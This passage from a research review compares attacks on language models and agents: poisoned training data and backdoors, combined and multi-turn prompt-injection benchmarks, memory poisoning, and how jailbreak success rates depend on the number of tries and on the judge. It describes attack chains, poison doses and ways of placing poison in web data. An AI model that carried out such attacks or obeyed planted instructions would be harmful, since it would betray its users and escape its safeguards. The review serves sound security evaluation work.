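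Zhang and colleagues objected that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were added after pre-training, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and that few real attackers would have that access. They planted their own jailbreak backdoor in pre-training, and it disappeared during standard safety training. Hu and colleagues' results with agents are partial evidence against the objection. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

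Hu and colleagues also found that the style of the poison matters. Fake conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger gave a final success rate of 3.2% with the file-path trigger, compared with 92.7% for ordinary prose that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than a belief. If so, earlier failures to make a pre-training backdoor last may be due more to how researchers wrote the poison than to the protection that safety training gives. None of these studies tried the prose method on a jailbreak backdoor.

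Whether a backdoor survives later training also depends on the kind of training. In experiments on software agents, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that clean training on example answers weakened a backdoor, while reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises tasks and gets rewards, generally preserved what was left of it and could strengthen it. A company that buys a model and trains it further may therefore not be able to rely on that training to remove a backdoor.

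Tools built to find backdoors do better than ordinary tests, but not reliably. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that generates prompts a suspect model may treat unusually. On the Llama-2 sleeper agent, the method's top-ranked prompts closely resembled the trigger, but none set off the backdoor. An investigator could use them to narrow the search but would still have to find the exact string.

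Shao and colleagues tested BEAT, a detector that flags inputs that suddenly change how likely a model is to refuse. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 98% of one strong style of injection on a model poisoned through preference data. It also caught 81% on the unpoisoned Llama-3, so it was mostly detecting the injection rather than the poison. It caught 25% on a model poisoned through example answers, and it caught none of the simplest injections.

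The best supported of the three claims is that poisoning can evade ordinary tests. It held for every attack in the table that used a secret trigger, whether the poison went into pre-training, fine-tuning or human feedback. PoisonedAlign has no secret trigger, so the right test does reveal the weakness.

### How much poison an attacker needs

For the 250-document experiment, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with up to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data, each of which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion:

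420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to show a more worrying behaviour, answering harmful requests when a trigger was present. When they increased the clean data for Llama-3.1 from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, so adding clean data is a poor defence.

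The pre-training result has narrow implications. The team trained the models to produce gibberish because that behaviour is easy to teach and measure. They did not put the models through realistic safety training, and in a separate test with a backdoor that switches language, further clean training slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code or bypassing safeguards, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiment makes poisoning more plausible but does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Later theoretical work adds that the stage of training matters as well as the size of the model (*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*,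 2026).

Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents in their main experiments on harmful agent behaviour, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command on 1.4% of prompts containing the planted string, again within 32 attempts and in a single training run. They did not test a dose this small with the more effective file-path trigger. All three of their models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't establish whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the data grow. If it does stay constant, 500,000 documents would be a very small share of a commercial training set.

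### Whether an attacker could place it

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker would first have to get it past web crawlers and filters. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, and points out that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. When they replaced real comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of one public dataset. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

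0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which automated commenting software could do. Placing 500,000 documents would mean trying almost 400 million pages.

Even the smaller figure is optimistic. The poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 short comments may not have the same effect as 250 long documents. Some developers also have a language model reword web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the gibberish attack, but about two-thirds of false claims written in natural language survived. Poison in ordinary prose, like Hu and colleagues', might therefore survive rewording.

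Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival. The heaviest dose of this text shifted the preferences of their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, by 19 percentage points after pre-training, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. The smallest model kept 7.4 points of a similar shift. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, in which larger models kept more of the backdoor. The two teams planted different behaviours and used different later training, so neither trend can be safely extrapolated to a model hundreds of times larger.

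The evidence that an attacker can place enough data is the weakest of the three, at least for pre-training. Graf and colleagues did not run a live attack, for good ethical reasons, and they used only one dataset's filters. Nobody has published a demonstration in which a poisoned document on a public website enters a commercial developer's training data and leads to a successful attack on the finished product.

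Fine-tuning data is a more realistic target for the email company's attackers. Shao and colleagues describe a user who rates an assistant's reply as good whenever it obeys an injected instruction. Those ratings could add poisoned examples to the next round of training. If the company fine-tunes its model on hostile emails that customers report, the reports already contain injections, and an attacker would only have to get some of them mislabeled. A hundred such examples among 1,000 would match the amount that PoisonedAlign used. The company can control this data, unlike its supplier's web text. It can record who sent each report, limit how many it accepts from one customer, and run the same injection tests on the model and a copy trained without the reports.

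## What benchmarks that combine attacks on agents have found

The experiments on poisoned training data each follow one attack chain on a handful of models. Benchmarks for agents cover more attack classes and more models, but most run each class separately and list the results side by side. This shows where an agent is weakest but not how attacks interact. A few benchmarks launch several attacks in the same task, and they usually report higher success rates than for any single attack. This is expected, because an attacker who tries three things should succeed more often than one who tries one. A combined test adds information only if its result differs from what the separate results predict.

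The simplest prediction assumes that the attacks succeed independently of one another. If three attacks work with probabilities a, b and c, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

Suppose the email assistant obeys 20% of hidden instructions and acts on 10% of false memories. If the two attacks work independently, an attacker who uses both should succeed 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% of the time. If a combined test gives 50%, each attack probably makes the other more effective. If it gives 20%, the false memories add nothing, perhaps because they work only on tasks where the hidden instructions already work.

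### Three attacks at once

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, built ten agents for ten settings, such as investment, medicine and e-commerce. Each agent has five ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 20 ordinary tools and 400 attack tools, such as one that wipes a database, and an attack succeeds if the agent calls the attack tool. All the tools are simulations. The team tested 13 models against attacks at four points:

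- In direct injection, the attacker adds an instruction to the user's own request, for example by running a prompt-writing service that the user relies on.
- In indirect injection, the attacker puts the instruction in a tool's response.
- In memory poisoning, the attacker gets a malicious plan into the database of past plans, which the agent consults when it meets a similar task.
- In the "Plan-of-Thought" backdoor, the attacker puts examples in the system prompt that teach the agent to add a malicious step whenever a trigger phrase appears.

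The paper reports four mixed attacks. These may be the four possible combinations of direct injection, indirect injection and memory poisoning (three pairs and all three together), but the main results cover only the combination of all three. None of the mixed attacks includes the backdoor.

On average, direct injection succeeded 72.7% of the time, the backdoor 42.1%, indirect injection 27.6% and memory poisoning 7.9%. The mixed attack succeeded 84.3% of the time, about 12 points more than direct injection alone. These rates aren't directly comparable, because those for direct and indirect injection are averages over five ways of wording the injected instruction, whereas the mixed attack uses only the wording that combines the other four.

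The undefended runs in the paper's defence experiments are a closer baseline. They appear to use a single wording, and their rates are 78.4% for direct injection and 28.0% for indirect injection. The table combines these rates with the memory results and adds the prediction for independent attacks, calculated separately for each model.

| Model | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Memory poisoning | Predicted if independent | Mixed attack |
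|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.5% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 84.8% | 89.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 56.0% | 19.8% | 95.7% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 87.8% | 45.5% | 1.9% | 93.4% | 85.5% |
| Mixtral (8x7B) | 43.3% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 49.1% | 54.8% |
| Average of all 13 | 78.4% | 28.0% | 7.9% | 84.4% | 84.3% |

The predictions are almost exactly right on average, and for ten of the 13 models they are within three points of the measured rate. Anyone with the separate results could therefore have estimated how well the mixed attack would do.

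Zhang and colleagues describe how the attacks could reinforce each other. The instruction added to the user's request makes the request resemble the malicious plan in memory, so the agent is more likely to retrieve that plan. The averages show no clear sign of this, but they can't rule it out. If the single attacks tend to succeed on the same tasks, the prediction that assumes independence is too high, and reinforcement could be raising the combined success rate to about that level. To find out, a tester would need the outcome of every attack on every task, as with union accuracy for image classifiers.

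The email company would also want to see results for an attack that combines an email with a planted false memory, which the main results don't include. An outsider could do both, but usually can't edit the customer's own request, and someone who can edit it hardly needs the other two attacks.

All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are of historical interest. Some low attack success rates also reflect a model's inability to complete tasks rather than resistance to attacks. Mixtral had the lowest average attack success rate, at 19.0%, but it completed none of its ordinary tasks even without an attack.

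### How the choice of trials changes a combined result

The most striking results on combined attacks come from *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a framework that adds attackers to existing tests of agents. One of these tests simulates an online shop and has 115 customer-service tasks. In the first version, an attacker uses the product catalogue to try to get the customer's name and postcode from the agent. In the combined version, the customer is also hostile and tries to get a refund that the shop's rules don't allow.

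| Model | Hostile catalogue | Hostile catalogue and customer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.8% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.4% | 69.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 39.5% |

With the attacks combined, the success rate doubles for GPT-4o and quadruples for GPT-4o mini. However, according to a footnote, the combined figures include only trials in which the conditions for triggering both attacks arose. For example, if those conditions arose in 50 of 100 trials, and an attack succeeded in 35 trials, all among those 50, the success rate would be 35% of all trials but 70% of the eligible ones. Excluding the other trials could therefore double the rate even if combining the attacks made neither more effective.

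The paper's results for the catalogue attack and the combined attack appear to cover different sets of tasks. GPT-4o's success rate on ordinary tasks without an attack is 51.3% in the rows for the catalogue attack and 43.4% in the rows for the combined attack, but the choice of attack should not affect that rate. Excluding trials is reasonable if testers want to know how an agent behaves once both attacks have reached it, but a shop that wants to know its customers' risk needs the rate over all trials.

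The separate test of hostile customers doesn't help make a prediction, because it involved airline bookings rather than a shop. Hostile customers in that test succeeded 29.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 2.7% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's resistance to such customers could explain why adding a hostile customer to the shop test barely changed Claude's result.

Boisvert and colleagues also looked for interference between the two attacks on GPT-4o. Both attacks succeeded in the same trial more often when the customer asked to cancel an order, and both failed more often when the customer asked to return one. The researchers suggest that the attackers may support each other during cancellations and obstruct each other during returns. But a cancellation might instead give both attackers more opportunities. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by running the same cancellation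 requests with each attack alone.

A second test used a copy of the Reddit website, where the attackers bought advertising space. Hidden instructions in banners succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 60.5% of tasks, and those in pop-up windows in 88.5%. If the two attacks worked independently, using both would succeed in 1 − 0.395 × 0.115 = 95.5% of tasks, and the measured rate was 96.4%. For GPT-4o, the prediction is 99.5% and the measured rate was 98.2%. Here too, the separate results were enough to predict the combined result. Both attacks are indirect prompt injections, so the test combined two locations for the same class of attack rather than two classes.

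### Attacks with harmless-looking parts

Some attacks combine steps that do no harm alone, so there are no separate success rates to multiply. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The attacker plants a calendar note that asks the agent to work through a to-do list. One planted item changes the user's emergency contact, and another sends a deposit to the emergency contact. Each item looks like an ordinary chore, but together they send the user's money to the attacker. Testing only one of the items could easily miss the attack.

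The DTap benchmark contains more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail, Slack and PayPal. An attacker can attack through the user's prompt, a tool's description, a skill (a package of instructions the agent loads for a particular kind of work) or something in the environment, such as an email. There are 3,876 attack tasks. After each one, a program checks the simulated service to see whether the attack worked, for instance whether money was transferred. The table shows attack success rates for two of the agents tested.

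| Where the attack enters | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Google ADK with Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 31.4% | 63.4% |
| Skill | 27.8% | 83.3% |
| Environment | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Skill and tool description | 43.6% | 64.1% |
| Environment and tool description | 32.1% | 65.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that combining entry points often raises an attack's success rate above that of each entry point alone. This was true for Claude Code when the attack used both a skill and a tool description. Against Gemini, a skill alone worked better than the two together. The drop was even larger for GPT-5.4 running on OpenAI's agent software, from 83.3% with skills alone to 43.6% with both.

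These drops don't show that the attacks interfere with each other. The rows appear to cover different tasks, and a malicious goal that needed two entry points may have been harder to achieve in the first place. The percentages in the skill row are also all multiples of 1/18, so it could cover as few as 18 tasks. With so few, the gap between 83.3% and 64.1% could easily be due to chance.

The attacks were strong but not tailored to each agent. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to compromise a stand-in agent running GPT-5.1, and the team then replayed the successful attacks unchanged against the other agents. An attacker who adapted the attacks to Claude Code or Gemini would probably succeed more often.

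DTap's to-do list and similar chains are the best evidence here that a combined test can find something that separate tests would miss. To measure how much the combination matters, testers would run each chain in full and then again with one part removed. DTap's main results don't include such runs.

### Attacks that build up over many turns

An attacker can also spread a single attack over time. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five such attacks with 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated environments. One language model planned each attack, and another adjusted it to the agent's responses.

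| Attack | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking: the user gradually persuades the agent to do something harmful | 59.8% | 46.2% | 27.2% |
| Tool chaining: the user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking steps | 94.6% | 95.9% | 73.3% |
| Objective drifting: planted text slowly changes the agent's priorities | 73.7% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| Task injection: planted text links the user's task to a malicious one | 21.5% | 43.1% | 0.0% |
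| Memory poisoning: planted text becomes a false note about the user | 51.3% | 67.3% | 38.8% |

AgentLAB lists its five attacks side by side and doesn't mix them. Even so, the breadth is useful. A company that tested Claude only for task injection would see a perfect score and miss a 73.3% success rate for tool chaining. The ranking of GPT-5.1 and Gemini also changes from row to row, which an overall average hides. (The published average for GPT-5.1, 69.9%, doesn't match its five rates, which average 60.2%.)

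Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of the extra turns by comparing task injection with an older attack that places one urgent message in the text an agent reads. The success rate rose from 2.1% with the single message to 21.5% with task injection on GPT-5.1, and from 62.5% to 79.9% on GPT-4o. It barely changed on Gemini, and neither attack worked on Claude. The two attacks differ in wording and ability to adapt as well as length, but when the team varied these factors, allowing more turns increased success more than allowing more rounds of rewording.

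Memory poisoning in AgentLAB is a two-stage chain, although the benchmark reports it as one attack. The agent first stores a hidden message as a fact about its user, and this false note later leads it to carry out a request that it would normally refuse. The benchmark includes only malicious tasks that GPT-5.1 consistently refused during vetting, so testing the same requests with an empty memory would have given a rate near zero. The planted notes therefore probably account for almost all of the 51.3% attack success rate against GPT-5.1.

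### Defences that work against one attack and not another

Agent Security Bench lists 11 defences, but three of its eight methods are counted twice because each is paired with two attacks. Zhang and colleagues matched each defence to single attacks and described none for the mixed attack. The best defence against direct injection, which rewrites the user's request before the agent sees it, reduced the average success rate from 78.4% to 44.5%. Another defence against direct injection, which puts markers around the user's request to separate it from injected text, raised the success rate on the smaller Llama 3 model from 33.8% to 62.8%. None of the three defences against indirect injection lowered that attack's 28.0% success rate by more than about three points.

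AgentLAB shows more clearly that a defence can work well against one attack and much less well against another. It tested the same detector, a small model trained to spot malicious instructions in retrieved text, against three attacks on GPT-5.1. The detector cut the success rate of objective drifting from 73.7% to 7.8% and of task injection from 21.5% to 2.8%, but of memory poisoning only from 51.3% to 38.5%. A false note about a user's preferences may not look like an instruction. Adding a safety reminder to Claude's system prompt also had uneven effects, cutting intent hijacking from 27.2% to 6.9% but tool chaining only from 73.3% to 57.9%. Testing one version of the email assistant separately against each attack would reveal gaps like these.

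Of these benchmarks, only DoomArena includes a defence under combined attack in its main results. In its shop, a second model, the judge, monitored the agent and stopped the task if it detected an attack. Without the judge, the hostile catalogue and the combined attack succeeded almost equally often against Claude. With it, the catalogue attack succeeded 11.3% of the time and the combined attack 20.6%. The judge may be less likely to detect two attacks together than one alone, in which case testing it against each attack separately would seriously overstate its protection. But the rule about eligible trials applies here too, so the difference could come from the selection of tasks.

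On the Reddit copy, the judge reduced the banner attack's success to zero, but it also ended every user task under attack, so the agents completed none of them.

### "Poisoning" without poisoned training data

Most of the attacks that these benchmarks call "poisoning" or "backdoor" change something the trained model reads and leave its training unchanged, so they don't test the attack chain that begins in a model's training data.

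| Benchmark | Term | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | Memory poisoning | Plans saved from earlier tasks |
| Agent Security Bench | Plan-of-Thought backdoor | Examples in the system prompt |
| AgentLAB | Memory poisoning | Notes about the user |
| DTap | Tool poisoning | The description of a tool |

To defend itself, the email company can inspect and delete everything in the last column, but it can't easily remove a backdoor from a model's weights.

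Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, use "backdoor" just as broadly. They sorted seven published attacks by whether the attack compromises an agent's planning, its retrieval of memories or documents, or its use of tools. Most of the memory attacks plant text in a database that the agent searches, which would count as indirect prompt injection under the NIST taxonomy. One planning attack, BadAgent, originally worked by poisoning fine-tuning data. Feng and colleagues implemented each attack as a change to a single component of an agent, and ran BadAgent only on open models.

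Attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded 43.6% of the time at the planning stage, 78.0% at the memory stage and 60.3% at the tool stage, averaged over question answering, coding and driving tasks. These are ordinary attack success rates, although the paper's abstract describes them as how often a trigger "persists" through an agent's work. Memory was also the weakest stage for Anthropic's and Google's models. The averages exclude a fourth kind of task, web shopping, where the pattern can reverse. On those tasks, a planning attack succeeded 97.4% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the three memory attacks never did.

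Many of the attacks barely affected ordinary performance. Under one memory attack, a Qwen model carried out the attacker's coding goal in 88.3% of triggered tasks, while its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 75.9%.

Each test in BackdoorAgent compromises one stage and leaves the other two clean. The tests therefore show how an attack on one stage can affect the rest of the agent's work, but not whether a backdoor in planning makes a poisoned memory more dangerous. None of the combined attacks in Agent Security Bench, DoomArena or DTap starts with a model trained on poisoned data, so the laboratory studies of poisoned training remain the best evidence on attacks that do.

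### Testing a single moment

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and makes the test smaller, freezing an agent at the moment it calls its language model. Each test, called a threat snapshot, contains the model's full input at that point, the place where the attacker can insert text, and a rule for scoring the model's response. This works because a language model keeps no memory between calls, so earlier events can affect it only through the text it receives now.

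The b³ benchmark has snapshots of ten invented applications, each with three levels of defence. To get strong attacks, its developers turned the snapshots into a game. The 947 players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded, and the developers kept the best 210. They tested 34 models, running 21 attacks five times on each of the 30 versions of the applications, or 3,150 attempts per model.

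Isolation makes it practical to use strong attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 210 selected attacks averaged 0.56 across the models in the game, compared with 0.18 for the attacks the team released publicly. A broad benchmark that relied on the weaker attacks would make every model look much safer. Isolation also makes it clearer why models differ, because they all receive the same text. Bazinska and colleagues found that letting a model reason before answering usually made it more secure, while larger models were not consistently safer than smaller ones. The order of the models also depended on the kind of task under attack, so even this narrow test doesn't produce one ranking that suits every company.

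However, the same model can be more vulnerable in one agent than in another. In DTap, indirect attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time when it ran on OpenAI's agent software and 35.6% when it ran on OpenClaw, another agent program. Direct attacks succeeded 58.8% and 38.6% of the time, respectively. A snapshot of the model alone is not designed to capture the effect of the surrounding software.

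Testing each step in isolation can also miss attacks that develop over several steps. Bazinska and colleagues reasonably argue that a model that is weak in a single step will be weak over many, but a model that resists attacks in a single step may still fail over a longer sequence. In AgentLAB, GPT-5.1 resisted almost all single-message injections, but a fifth of the longer ones succeeded. In tool chaining, a tester who examined any one step might see a sensible response to a harmless request.

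In principle, testers can cover a longer attack with a chain of snapshots, one for each step. For the email company, the first snapshot could test whether the assistant stores a false note from a hostile email, and the second whether it acts on that note when a customer asks about an invoice. Because the second snapshot already contains the note, it measures how likely the second step is to work if the first has succeeded, which separate tests usually don't measure. However, this method only covers attacks that testers have already thought of.

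The company would also need to know how often the assistant retrieves the note. If the assistant retrieves it for one invoice question in ten, and acts on it half of those times, the attack succeeds on 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of invoice questions. The company can measure the 50% from the snapshot, but to measure the 10% it would have to run the assistant's real memory system.

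## Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Attack success rates are all percentages, but papers can differ in what they count as a success and which trials or tasks they include. Hu and colleagues counted a backdoor as successful if it worked at least once in 32 attempts. In DoomArena's combined test, Boisvert and colleagues left out trials in which the conditions for both attacks never arose. AgentLAB includes only malicious tasks that GPT-5.1 had refused. Each choice is defensible, but nobody could use the three sets of results to rank the attacks by danger.

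Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain what makes a comparison meaningful. They start with a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Doctors care about these figures because they estimate how future patients will do. If the trial had measured two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one, the comparison would be meaningless, however many patients took part.

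An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack achieves a goal of the kind the testers care about. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The probabilities they estimate must mean the same thing, or at least be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its own probability accurately (measurement validity).

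To pin down the underlying quantity, they define a threat model with three parts:

- The success criteria state which responses count as harmful, as a perfect judge would apply them.
- The goals are the range of harmful requests an attacker might make, and how common each is.
- The conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

In a real test, an imperfect judge applies the success criteria, and a short list of requests represents the goals. Flaws in either the judge or the list can make a success rate invalid. For example, Chu and colleagues tested jailbreaks with 160 supposedly forbidden requests, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Their highest success rates against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 80%, were for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy. They found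 that answering would clearly break the policy for one request, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers such requests isn't necessarily unsafe.

### One try or 392

The number of tries can greatly change an attack's success rate. Huang and colleagues compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2. GCG uses the model's internals to search for a string of characters to add to a request. They ran the search for 500 steps, took one answer from the model, and got a success rate of 0.31. Their own method varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. It took eight answers with each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer for the judge to assess, and the success rate was 0.89.

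Suppose each try has only a 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one of 392 independent tries works is

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%

A very weak method could therefore beat 0.89 if it had 392 tries and the scoring model always picked out a success. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using a scoring model instead of the judge to choose the answer lowered the success rate only modestly. They claim only that we can't tell from the two figures whether GCG is better. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using strings from different steps of its search.

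The average one-try success rate isn't enough to calculate a many-try rate. For example, two assistants might each receive 100 forbidden requests. Assistant A always answers 20 of them and always refuses the other 80, while Assistant B answers each request 20% of the time.

| Tries per request | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 20% | 89% |
| 49 | 20% | Over 99.9% |

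Real models show a milder version of this pattern. Chouldechova and colleagues took 49 answers per request from Llama 2 models at each of 49 settings. The settings included temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The one-try success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working, which was enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

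Simply repeating a request is a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took the requests from Chu and colleagues' study of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, undisguised, to the smallest Llama 2 chat model 50 times. 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best jailbreak reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is weak evidence that the best jailbreak works better than repetition. A jailbreak that needs 50 tries should be called sophisticated only if it beats 50 plain repetitions.

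The rate the email company needs depends on its attackers. A customer who wants a phishing message can ask repeatedly, so a one-try rate would far understate the risk. If the company suspends accounts after five refusals, the five-try rate is more relevant. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that a provider can spot many very similar prompts more easily than one carefully prepared prompt. They want researchers to clearly separate the results for these two kinds of attack.

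### Errors by the judge

Suppose two tests use the same goals and the same number of tries. Their results can still differ because the judge makes different mistakes. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The middle rows of the table follow from their figures.

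| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (a) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Successes the judge recognises (t) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Failures the judge counts as successes (f) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Measured success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B looks considerably less safe, but only because the judge is quicker to call its answers harmful. A company that knows t and f for each system can correct the rates by solving for a:

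a = (measured rate − f) ÷ (t − f)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for A and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for B. To estimate t and f, people have to check a sample of the judge's decisions on each system. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely do this.

Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results in which a jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. The model comparison covered four models, all derived from the same Mistral model.

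The most extreme case is in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight jailbreaks on three small open models, with 50 requests per model. One jailbreak translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that looks only for refusal phrases, and 2.7% according to a language model that checks whether the answer is specific and convincing. It ranked first of the eight under the first judge and last under the second. The researchers looked at 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but also no useful help.

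The chance that a judge error produces a false success also grows with the number of tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, an attack that produces 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of at least one false success. Beyer and colleagues warn that this inflates the success rates of attacks with many tries, and recommend manually checking at least a sample of the answers, for instance 100.

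Nguyen and colleagues show in one experiment that both the number of tries and the choice of judge affect the success rate. With one try each, none of their 50 undisguised requests succeeded against Llama 2 under any judge. With 100 tries each, the success rate was 100% according to the refusal-phrase judge, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to the language-model judge. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated about 42%. The extra tries exposed real failures, but the refusal-phrase judge probably misclassified more than half of the requests it counted as successes.

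For the email company, this problem is worse for jailbreaks than for injections. A program that checks outgoing mail can tell almost perfectly whether an invoice was sent, but deciding whether a message would help a phisher takes judgement. Some of the difference between the company's jailbreak and injection rates may therefore come from the judges.

### What one attempt means for each attack class

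Chouldechova and colleagues apply their framework only to prompting attacks. They think measurement theory can also help with attacks that rely on fine-tuning or access to a model's weights, but say these require a different setup, which they don't provide. Anyone comparing a poisoning result with a jailbreak result therefore has to work out what the two have in common, starting with what counts as one attempt.

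| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | One prompt or conversation | One hostile email, and the assistant's whole run on a task that makes it read the email | Getting the poison into the data, one training run, and a message with the trigger |
| Trying again | Another prompt, seconds later | Another email, with another chance of detection | Another message if the backdoor took hold; otherwise a wait for the next training run |
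| What a typical test counts | Forbidden requests answered | Combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal in which the attack worked | Triggered prompts that an already poisoned model obeys |

The last column has two sample sizes, the number of models poisoned and the number of prompts sent to each. If researchers poison one model and send it 1,000 triggered prompts, they measure that model's success rate very precisely but learn little about how often poisoning works, because they have tried it only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they train five models. The backdoor takes hold in four, which obey 98% of triggered prompts, and the fifth obeys none. The average is 78%, although no model behaves that way. It is more useful to report "four runs out of five, and 98% in those four". Souly and colleagues trained 72 models in their main pre-training experiment, so they had some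 evidence of how results vary between runs. Hu and colleagues' result for a small dose came from a single run.

Chen and colleagues measured a success rate of about 98% for phishing injections with the trigger, but this rate also applies only to attackers who have already poisoned the training data. If one attacker in a thousand gets that far, fewer than one in a thousand will succeed. An ordinary injection that works 2% of the time would then be the more serious threat, despite its much lower published rate.

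Success rates are also hard to compare when the tests differ in difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues object to claims that a model is more vulnerable in one area of risk than in another, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. They compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. The same objection applies to comparisons between attack classes. If the email company's injections succeed 30% of the time and its jailbreaks 10%, the injections may have been better written.

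They make an exception only when both sets of goals reflect what people really ask a deployed system, because the rates then show which harm occurs more readily in practice. The email company could sample the forbidden requests and hostile emails it actually receives, although it would miss any it failed to notice. It can't do this for poisoning because it doesn't know of any cases.

Different tests can still give comparable results. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a Canadian company measuring toxic speech would need different procedures in English and French, but the same definition of toxicity. The email company can compare the success rates of hidden instructions and false memories if both tests count stolen invoices and give the attacker the same time and knowledge. The jailbreak rate for phishing messages concerns a different harm and a different attacker, so better measurement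 alone wouldn't make it comparable.

### Equal query budgets and unstable rates

To make attacks comparable, Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate, so that researchers compare how often attacks succeed with the same effort or how much effort they need to succeed equally often. When the budget is fixed, its size can determine which attack has the higher success rate. On the Vicuna model, Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which hides a request inside a layered science-fiction story, with a method that repeatedly rewrites the request.

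| Budget per request | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original: one answer for DeepInception; five searches of up to five rounds for rewriting | 32% | 64% |
| Revised: up to five answers each, with one search for rewriting | 66% | 16% |

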